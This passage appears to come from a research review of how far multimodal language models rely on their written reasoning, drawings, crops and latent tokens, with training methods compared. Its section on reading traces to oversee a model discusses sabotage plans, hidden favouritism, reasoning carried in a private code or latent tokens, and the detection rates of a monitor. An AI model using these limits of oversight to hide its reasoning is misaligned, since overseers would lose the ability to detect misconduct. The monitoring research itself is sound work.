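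They found the opposite pattern in OpenAI's o4-mini, where removing one sentence of the reasoning changed 88% of the answers about reviews. They attribute this to RL training for reasoning. But when the model received only one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer just 1.6% of the time, while guessing between the two possible answers would match about half the time. Many of its replies to the altered reasoning probably contained no valid answer, in which case the 88% doesn't measure how much the model relies on its reasoning.

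In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion about RL. They had o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 questions, then placed the argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. To count as faithful, a model had to be consistent both with and without the inserted argument, and the argument had to change its reasoning or answer. Twelve open-weight models failed this test in 49.7% of cases. The models passed 70% of the time on legal questions, 28% on mathematics and 24% on programming.

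Most failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of influence. Typically, a model continued from the flawed argument for B, then answered A without explaining what was wrong with the argument. It had evidently worked out A in a way the text doesn't show. But it was responding to an argument it had not written, and such inconsistencies were comparatively rare in its own unaltered solutions. The 49.7% therefore doesn't measure the share of ordinary reasoning that models ignore.

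Adding RL after SFT lowered the pass rate from 60.1% to 46.3% in one family of 7-billion-parameter models and from 61.4% to 50.9% in another. This is a better comparison than the one Basu and Chakraborty make, because the models in each family share a base model. But it doesn't show that RL always lowers the pass rate, since a model from the first family trained with RL but not SFT scored 58.7%. Han and colleagues suggest that the drop comes from the rewards, which are mostly based on the answer and the layout and not on whether the reasoning supports the answer.

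### Learning the layout of a solution

Format imitation also occurs in text. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on only ten examples. They damaged the examples in different ways and averaged the model's accuracy over five tests.

| Ten training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8% |
| Correct step-by-step solutions | 64.0% |
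| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% |
| Solutions with the steps shuffled | 52.4% |
| Solutions with garbled text | 51.6% |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7% |
| Answers without steps | 8.3% |

Ten examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so they must mainly have shown it how to present what it could already do. Models with less existing ability gained far less. The same ten correct examples raised DeepSeek-Math-7B from 9.9% to 10.2% on a slightly larger set of tests, and Llama-3.1-8B from 3.6% to 11.2%. Accuracy peaked with ten examples from each source and was slightly lower with up to 2,500.

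This kind of format imitation differs from the one that Zhang and colleagues blame for their geometry result. The mathematics model learned a layout from examples whose content hardly mattered, but it may have relied fully on the steps it then wrote. It seems to have needed those steps, since training it to answer without them removed most of its ability, leaving a score of 8.3%. Content also mattered somewhat, because shuffling or garbling the steps lowered the score by about 12 points.

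Models that learn by copying solutions can write text that looks like reasoning but lacks some of its properties. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares models with people on six kinds of reasoning problem. Models trained with RL showed some alignment with how difficult people found the problems, but models that had learned by copying solutions lost this alignment.

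A bad result soon after SFT may also be temporary. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problems can fall and then recover as training on long solutions continues. The geometry model that learned to draw made only two passes over its examples, so longer training might have narrowed its gap.

### Irrelevant steps that raise accuracy

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes. Some models learned from the route alone. Others learned from the route preceded by a record of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze. For a third group, the researchers swapped these records between mazes, so that each maze came with its own correct route but a different maze's search record.

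| Training mazes | Test mazes | Route only | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same kind | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves with loops | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped search records never produced a valid record for the maze alongside a correct route, yet they did at least as well as those trained on correct records. RL then made the models' routes more accurate, but not their search records. In one model trained on correct records, route accuracy on loop-free mazes rose from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the share of correct routes with a valid record fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

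A similar result holds outside mazes. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that a question-answering model did better when trained on incorrect intermediate steps than on correct ones. The steps that people found easiest to follow also did not give the highest accuracy.

One explanation is that extra tokens provide extra computation. A model performs a new set of calculations for each token, and it can use these to work on the answer even if the token itself is irrelevant. If a model instead uses the content of a step, for example by taking its next move from "the exit is to the left of the long wall", it will go wrong when someone changes "left" to "right". The answer will stay the same if the model only needs the extra calculations, perhaps even if the sentence is replaced with any other of the same length. Dots didn't help the model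 in the experiment by Lanham and colleagues, but it had never learned to calculate with them, whereas the maze models trained on search records from the start.

The maze models may also have benefited from the search records during training. Half a million records contain a lot of information about coordinates, walls and neighboring squares, even when they describe the wrong maze. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by removing the record that a trained model writes, or replacing it with one for another maze. If accuracy collapsed without a record but survived the replacement, the model would need the tokens but not their content. Monet, the model with latent visual tokens, behaved this way before RL when researchers gave it tokens from an unrelated image.

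Swapping a small share of the records in the training set lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than meaning. One would also expect this result if models learn to rely on records that are usually right and ignore those that never are.

### When a problem is too hard to solve without writing

Extra tokens with fixed content, such as dots, can't replace every kind of written step. A language model passes information upward through its layers as it processes each token, and later tokens can use what earlier ones produced at lower layers. But a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token. Dots can therefore let a model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer series in which each calculation depends on the previous result.

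Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a formal argument. They measure the longest chain of operations that a model can carry out between one readable step and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, their upper limit is

11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the context. With the maximum of 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17 and the limit is 11,662. These are elementary operations such as adding two numbers, so they amount to far fewer steps of reasoning in the ordinary sense. If a problem needs a longer chain, the model has to pass intermediate results through its written tokens.

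That limit could rise as models change. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a related measure and find that it has grown only slowly in open-weight models in recent years. It mostly follows the number of layers, and ordinary further training doesn't affect it. But a model could still learn to do more within the same limit, so problems that once required written steps may no longer need them.

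The argument also doesn't guarantee that a person can understand what the model writes. The tokens must carry the information, but they could do so in a private code. And the argument doesn't cover latent tokens in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a model that feeds itself internal vectors nobody can interpret can carry out long chains of reasoning without any readable step. Latent visual tokens also allow this, unlike drawings in pixels.

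The best experimental support comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Researchers chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. If the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as a puzzle about pasta whose solution was four less than the answer.

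The researchers first measured whether each model could solve a clue without writing anything. They then examined 21,272 solutions with clues that the models could solve only by writing. In all but three, the model either wrote out the main steps of solving the clue or mentioned using it, and those three may have been labeling errors.

This supports the claim that necessary steps appear in the text, but the models still didn't reliably state that they were using a clue. A model might write out a calculation from the clue but give a false source for the numbers. The prompt also pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them write about the clues more than they normally would.

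METR's result and the addition problems are good evidence that models use their written reasoning as a whole when they can't solve a problem without it. But a model may fail completely without written steps and still not need any particular sentence, as with Kimi-K2.5.

### Reading traces to oversee a model

People overseeing a model can learn more from what its reasoning trace contains than from what it leaves out. A written plan to sabotage a task is a strong warning even if some of it didn't affect the outcome. The absence of such a plan is reassuring only if the model would have had to write it down. A model probably has to write down its plan for a long, complicated deception, but it may be able to favor one job applicant over another without writing down the reason.

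Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using written reasoning also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so. In tests by Basu and Chakraborty, removing any one reasoning step changed Claude Opus's answers to medical questions less than 2% of the time. This could mislead doctors, who may assume that a diagnosis depends on every step the model writes.

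Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, test whether a person can follow the written reasoning and whether it contains everything they would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models did well on both measures when solving hard problems. The researchers warn that this doesn't test a model that is trying to hide something, and a complete argument isn't necessarily the one the model used.

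Reasoning can work well for automatic monitoring even when it is incomplete. METR built a detector that was given the problem and the model's solution, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the solutions that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well on clues so simple that the models often didn't mention them.

These rates would still produce many false alarms if misconduct were rare. If 100 of 100,000 solutions involved misconduct, the detector would flag about 99 of them, along with roughly 3,800 solutions without any, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. A person would have to examine the flagged cases, preferably by rerunning the model with the suspicious step changed or removed.

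Overseers should also give little weight to a model's statement that it has double-checked its answer. The check may come long after the answer is settled, and overseers can't tell from the words alone whether finding an error would have changed it. Those with access to the model's internal state can look for the point at which the answer becomes predictable, as Boppana and colleagues did.

### Why text has an advantage over drawings

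Most models answer in text, so a written step is already in the same form as the answer. A model that writes "x = √2" can copy those tokens into its answer. If it instead draws a point P to the right of the vertical axis, it has to encode the picture, find P, work out which side of the axis it is on, and convert that into the sign of its x-coordinate. After a mistake at any of these stages, the answer no longer follows from the drawing. Language models are also trained on far more text in which each sentence follows from earlier ones than examples of someone drawing a figure and then reasoning from it.

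In the models that Liu and colleagues tested, which answer in words, mistakes in the text did far more damage than wrong crops. But the model that Xu and colleagues trained to answer in pictures depended more on its drawings than on its text. How much a model uses a reasoning step may therefore depend more on whether the step is in the same form as the answer than on whether it is text or a picture.

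Written reasoning also tends to contain information that appears nowhere else, such as an intermediate result in a long calculation, whereas a crop only repeats part of the photograph. Most comparisons between text and pictures are therefore unfair.

The parabola problem would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could give a model either the sentence "P is in the first quadrant" or a figure that shows only that, then change the quadrant in each. If the model switched its answer to −√2 after the false sentence but not after the false figure, the difference would come from the medium, since both carry the same information.

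## What training makes later steps depend on drawings?

The best evidence is for training that hides part of the problem from the model when it answers, so that it has to get the missing information from its drawing. A model trained this way lost accuracy on most tests when it couldn't see what it had drawn, while a model trained with ordinary SFT on the same data was almost unaffected. Rewarding better drawings improves them, but it increased the model's reliance on them only slightly in the one study that measured this.

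When a model writes text, makes a drawing, and then answers, a method can train it to draw what its text describes, reward the quality of the drawing, or change what the model can access when it answers. Zhang and colleagues used a three-verifier reward for geometry that was meant to cover all three steps, but it grades only the drawing and whether it matches the text.

### From text to drawing and back

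Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking*, describe a model that fails to connect its text and drawings in either direction while solving a maze. The model plans a series of moves, then draws a path that doesn't match the plan and goes through walls. It then writes that the path reaches the goal without hitting any walls. The researchers call this modal isolation, meaning that text and pictures alternate without informing each other.

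They define a loss at each boundary. Let a be the state of the puzzle that the text asks for, b the state that the picture shows, and c the state that the next piece of text reads from the picture. If d measures the difference between two states, the loss for a solution with K pictures is

L = Σᵢ [α d(aᵢ, bᵢ) + β d(bᵢ, cᵢ)], for i = 1 to K,

where α and β set the weight of each boundary. Suppose the text asks for a picture with the player in column 5, the picture shows column 6, and the next piece of text says column 5. Both terms are positive, even though the text is right about where the player should be. If the next piece of text says column 6 instead, the second term is zero, but the mistake in the drawing has now entered the reasoning. Li and colleagues don't calculate d directly. An AI judge gives each picture or piece of text a 1 or a 0.

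The MoTiF method trains a separate copy of BAGEL for each of four kinds of puzzle. It starts from about 8,000 correct solutions for each kind, with a correct picture at each intermediate step. For the first stage, the researchers replace one picture in a solution with a wrong one and have Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrite the text after it to point out the mistake, then either continue or ask for the picture again. BAGEL learns from this text, but the training loss leaves out the wrong pictures so that the model doesn't learn to draw them.

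When the text continues without a new picture, Gemini is instructed to reason from what the correct picture should have shown. A model that learns this will write something different after a wrong drawing, which counts as causal reliance, but it should still give the same answer. A test that only counts changed answers would miss this reliance. The model can detect a wrong drawing only if it can tell from the text or the original problem what the picture should show, so the drawing serves as a check on the reasoning rather than the only record of a result.

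The second stage uses RL to improve the pictures. The model receives the beginning of a correct solution, up to a drawing instruction, and generates 16 pictures. The judge compares them with the correct picture. Neither stage rewards the final answer.

| Training | Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Mazes | Changing objects in a scene | Tracking a bouncing ball | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 10.1% | 45.3% | 29.3% | 25.4% |
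| First stage | 43.7% | 67.1% | 87.7% | 70.3% | 67.2% |
| Both stages | 50.0% | 70.6% | 90.7% | 72.7% | 71.0% |

Most of the gain came in the first stage, which also used thousands of worked solutions to teach BAGEL to solve these puzzles. The paper has no results for a model trained only on the uncorrupted solutions, so we can't tell how much the wrong pictures contributed. The second stage added between 2.3 and 6.3 points on each type of puzzle. The published percentages are consistent with tests of 75 to 126 problems, so these gains would be roughly two to eight problems per test.

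After the second stage, the judge accepted 70.9% of the pictures, up from 64.7%. The judge's score for reading pictures and reasoning from them fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.5%. Answers improved after training on pictures alone, which is indirect evidence that they depend on the pictures. But the text and image generators share parameters, so this stage could have changed the text too. Li and colleagues infer that the answers rely on the pictures from accuracy and the judge's scores, and they didn't remove or swap pictures at test time.

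### Rewarding better pictures

*Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) also uses RL on BAGEL's pictures, but rewards the final answer as well. In its method, BRAID, a correct answer makes both the text and the pictures that led to it more likely. GPT-5.2 also scores each picture on four points: whether it carries out the intended operation accurately, contains no invented content, provides useful evidence for the answer, and is unlikely to mislead. A picture gains or loses credit according to how its scores compare with those of other pictures in the same group of solutions.

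| Training | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|
| None | 59.46% |
| SFT | 61.99% |
| SFT, then RL on text only | 62.10% |
| SFT, then RL on text and pictures, without GPT-5.2's scores | 62.68% |
| SFT, then full BRAID | 65.19% |

RL on text alone added almost nothing to SFT, which suggests that better pictures led to better answers. But this ablation is weak evidence that the model relies on its drawings, because training choices unrelated to drawing had effects of similar size. The average fell from 65.19% to 61.93% when the model updated on all its new solutions at once instead of in two batches, and to 62.63% when SFT and RL used separate problems instead of overlapping sets.

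A published example also shows why accuracy isn't enough. In a visual search, the version trained with RL on text alone drew distorted pictures and described things that weren't there, but it and the other versions all answered correctly.

BRAID's score on V\* Bench rose from 57.6% to 68.4%. Testing BRAID without its pictures on this benchmark would be especially useful, because Lu and colleagues found that ThinkMorph, also built on BAGEL, scored 58.1% with its pictures and 64.9% without them.

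### Rewarding crops that another model can use

Liu and colleagues found that wrong crops barely affected DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They attribute this to the models' training rewards, which encouraged cropping regardless of what the crops showed. Their own reward adds a bonus for crops that contain enough evidence to answer the question and little else.

When the model finishes a solution, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model, receives the question, the crops and their coordinates, but not the full photograph. If it answers correctly, the sufficiency score s is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The minimality score m compares the size of the crops with the average for a group of eight solutions to the same question:

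m = average number of image tokens in the group / number of image tokens in this solution,

with a maximum of 2. The full reward is

R = reward for the answer + reward for the format + 0.5 × s × m.

If the group averages 400 image tokens, a sufficient crop of 200 tokens has m = 2 and earns a bonus of 1, while a sufficient crop of 800 tokens earns 0.25. An insufficient crop earns nothing, however small it is. When Liu and colleagues left out m, the model learned to return the whole photograph, usually twice. With m included, its crops covered about 4% of the photograph on V\* Bench.

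The crops did improve. Human annotators judged 71.7% of them sufficient on V\* Bench, compared with 43.7% for Pixel-Reasoner, whose training recipe Liu and colleagues adapted. Accuracy on V\* Bench was 91.1%, compared with 85.9% for Pixel-Reasoner, but the lead on the two versions of HR-Bench was only 0.8 and 1.4 points. Better crops did not consistently go with higher accuracy across models and question types.

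To measure reliance, the researchers repeated their earlier interventions. The table shows the change in accuracy on V\* Bench, in percentage points.

| What changed | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner | Model trained with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | −1.05 | −1.64 | −3.66 |
| Text | −13.09 | −8.20 | −17.80 |

The loss of 3.66 points is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but it is only 7 of 191 questions. The p-value implies that all seven answers went from right to wrong. Wrong crops had changed six outcomes for DeepEyes, two of them for the better. So the new reward hardly increased the number of outcomes that depended on the crops, but every change was now for the worse. Replacing the crops with noise lowered accuracy by 3.14 points and masking the relevant object lowered it by 2.62, but neither drop is significant. The overall effects of wrong crops on HR-Bench weren't significant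 either.

The effect of mistakes in the text was 9.6 points larger than for Pixel-Reasoner, and the effect of wrong crops was 2.0 points larger. Part of the increase in the text effect could come from the crops, because the crop test leaves the model's written description of them unchanged. Measuring the probability of the correct answer, as *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* does for latent tokens, might reveal effects of wrong crops that are too small to change the answer.

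The reward doesn't measure whether the model used a crop to reach its answer. A model could answer from the full photograph and then crop the right object to earn the bonus. The bonus usefully encourages the model to provide evidence that someone else can check, but the model's answer may not depend on that evidence.

### Hiding part of the problem from the answer

In *How and What to Imagine?*, Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about two overlapping views of a room, such as which object is closest to the desk. Before answering, the model draws a picture that relates the views, such as a panorama. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model can ignore the picture and answer from the original views.

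Their method, View Dropout, makes this harder during training. It chooses one view at random and hides a rectangle covering half of that view from the answer tokens. The drawing tokens can still access both views in full, so the panorama can include the part hidden from the answer tokens.

The method works by changing attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token takes from the others. The model gives every accessible token k a score sₖ and turns the scores into weights:

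weight of token k = exp(sₖ + Mₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + Mⱼ).

View Dropout changes M from its usual value of 0 to −∞ for the hidden area, which makes the attention weight exactly 0. BAGEL encodes each view twice, once for understanding and once for generating images, so View Dropout has to hide both encodings of the area. The model trains with nothing hidden for the first 500 steps, with the area hidden in a growing share of examples for the next 1,500, and with it hidden in every example for the remaining 5,000.

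The model may still get the hidden information in other ways. The two views overlap, so part of the hidden area may be visible in the other view. The model can also still access the question tokens when it answers, and these may have picked up information from the full views.

The researchers trained BAGEL on 7,921 questions about computer-generated rooms, then tested it on similar rooms and on five benchmarks of real scenes.

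| Training | Similar rooms | Real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 33.3% |
| Answers without drawings | 80.6% | 35.1% |
| Panoramas, ordinary SFT | 85.2% | 37.6% |
| Panoramas, View Dropout | 84.0% | 40.0% |

View Dropout raised accuracy on real scenes by 2.4 points (p = 0.018) and lowered it slightly on similar rooms. The gain on real scenes was 0.7 points when the model drew the room from above and 0.9 points when it marked matching objects in the two views. With panoramas, SenseNova-U1's score rose from 34.2% to 36.7%. But on the four benchmarks that allow a fair comparison, SenseNova-U1 scored 35.5% with View Dropout and 35.0% when trained to answer without drawing.

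The gain with panoramas may be partly luck. The researchers tried seven versions of the method, and six scored below the 37.6% from ordinary SFT. Hiding 30% of a view gave 32.6%, and hiding 50% from the start of training gave 33.7%. They kept the version that did best on these same benchmarks, and the p-value doesn't account for that choice. Still, the settings they chose also helped with the other drawings and with SenseNova-U1, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

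The researchers also tested whether the model relied on its panorama by letting it draw one as usual, then blocking access to it while the model answered. This barely changed accuracy for the model trained with ordinary SFT, but it lowered accuracy on three of four benchmarks for the model trained with View Dropout. On one of these, MMSI-Bench, they divided the questions into six categories. Accuracy fell significantly only on questions that required measuring or comparing things in the two views, by 10.1 points (p = 0.025). If blocking the panorama had no effect, there would still be about a 14% chance of a result that strong in at least one of six categories. The pattern makes sense, though, because a panorama can show which of two objects is wider but not which direction is north.

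Blocking the panorama doesn't show what the model took from it. Swapping in a panorama of the same room with one object moved would.

The same study shows why attention is a poor measure of reliance. After ordinary SFT, 63.6% of the answer's attention to images went to the panorama, yet blocking the panorama made almost no difference. View Dropout raised this share only to 65.2%.

*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) applies a stricter restriction, letting the model access the image only through 16 latent tokens during one stage of training. A comparison model had the same number of tokens but skipped this stage, and removing its tokens did not change its accuracy of 79.51%. When the researchers imposed the same restriction at test time, the comparison model fell to 43.44%, about the level of guessing, while the model trained with the restriction scored 70.49%. The tokens of the model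 trained this way therefore carried a lot of useful information, but this doesn't show how much it relies on them when it can see the image directly.

*Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) gradually introduces a similar restriction, until the model has to answer from the latent tokens without direct access to the image or the question.

### Choosing problems that need a drawing

Researchers can also encourage models to rely on their drawings by choosing suitable training problems. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) argues this for images supplied with problems. If a model can earn its reward without looking at the image, RL may strengthen strategies that don't use it. The paper recommends problems that require the visual skill researchers want to teach and that the model solves only some of the time.

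GRPO scores each solution relative to the group sampled for the same problem, so the model learns from the answers only when some are right and others wrong. A problem that requires a drawing is therefore of little use for RL if the model never manages to make that drawing.

How much ThinkMorph depends on its drawings varies by task. It was trained with ordinary interleaved SFT, which did not force it to use them. Yet when Lu and colleagues removed its drawings on route-planning puzzles, or replaced them with blank pictures, noise or copies of the input, accuracy fell by 45 to 52 points. On two jigsaw tests and a test of visual details, its answer stayed the same on 95% to 97% of questions when the drawings were left out, about as often as when the model was rerun with them. On one of the jigsaw tests, ThinkMorph wrote its answer before drawing in 41% of cases, and it kept that answer 98%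 of the time.

RL can also make a model stop using pictures. In two matched training runs, Shao and colleagues returned either the image from each tool call or a line of placeholder text. The model that received images gradually stopped using the tool and answered directly, probably because this earned about as much reward. The model that received only text ended up doing at least as well, so returning the images brought no extra benefit on the problems in that training set.

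### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it trains | What it requires | Evidence of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three verifiers | Match with the text and quality of the drawing | Automatic checks of each drawing | Inferred from accuracy and drawing scores |
| MoTiF | Text to drawing, and drawing to text | Correct pictures for each step and an AI judge | Inferred from accuracy and judge scores |
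| BRAID | Quality of the drawing | Interleaved examples and an AI judge for each picture | Inferred from accuracy and ablations |
| Sufficiency and minimality reward | Quality of the crop | A 72-billion-parameter judge, but no marked regions | Intervention: wrong crops cost 3.66 points on V\* Bench |
| View Dropout | Drawing to answer | A correct drawing for each training problem | Intervention: hiding the drawing lowered accuracy on three of four benchmarks |
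| Latent tokens as the only route to the image | Latent tokens to answer | An extra training stage | Intervention: the tokens carried useful information when the image was hidden |

View Dropout adds little computation because it only changes which tokens the model can access when it answers. But it needs correct drawings, which are easy to make for computer-generated rooms but not for photographs. The reward for crops works with ordinary photographs and questions, but a large judge model must examine every solution during training.

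### When reliance lowers accuracy

A model that relies on its drawings will also follow them when they are wrong. Suppose it answers 70% of questions correctly without a drawing, 90% after a correct drawing and 20% after a wrong one. If p is the share of correct drawings, its accuracy with drawings is

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

This is higher than 70% only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Below that, the model would do better to ignore its drawings.

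On Viveiros and colleagues' rotation puzzles, LanteRn scored 86% with correct latent tokens but only 33% with its own.

View Dropout has the same problem, because it makes a model use its drawings without making them better. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, either correct panoramas or the ones that BAGEL drew after training with View Dropout. Correct panoramas raised its accuracy by 10.8 points. BAGEL's panoramas made no difference overall. They helped with directions, distances and counting, but lowered accuracy by 13.7 points on questions about which object appears in both views.

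On MindCube, a benchmark of real scenes, BAGEL scored 41.1% when trained to answer without drawing, 36.9% after ordinary SFT with panoramas, and 34.1% with View Dropout. Greater reliance on its panoramas may have contributed to this decline, but the researchers don't report how accurate the panoramas were on this benchmark.

One remedy is to train the model to answer from the flawed drawings it makes, as in the second stage of *WM-VLM* (2026). Another is to combine View Dropout with MoTiF's corrupted pictures, so that the model learns both to use a drawing and to reject a bad one. These goals partly conflict, because the model has to compare a drawing with the original problem to recognize a bad one, and View Dropout hides part of that problem when the model answers. A combined method might therefore let the model check the drawing against both full views first, and hide part of a view only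 when the model writes the answer.
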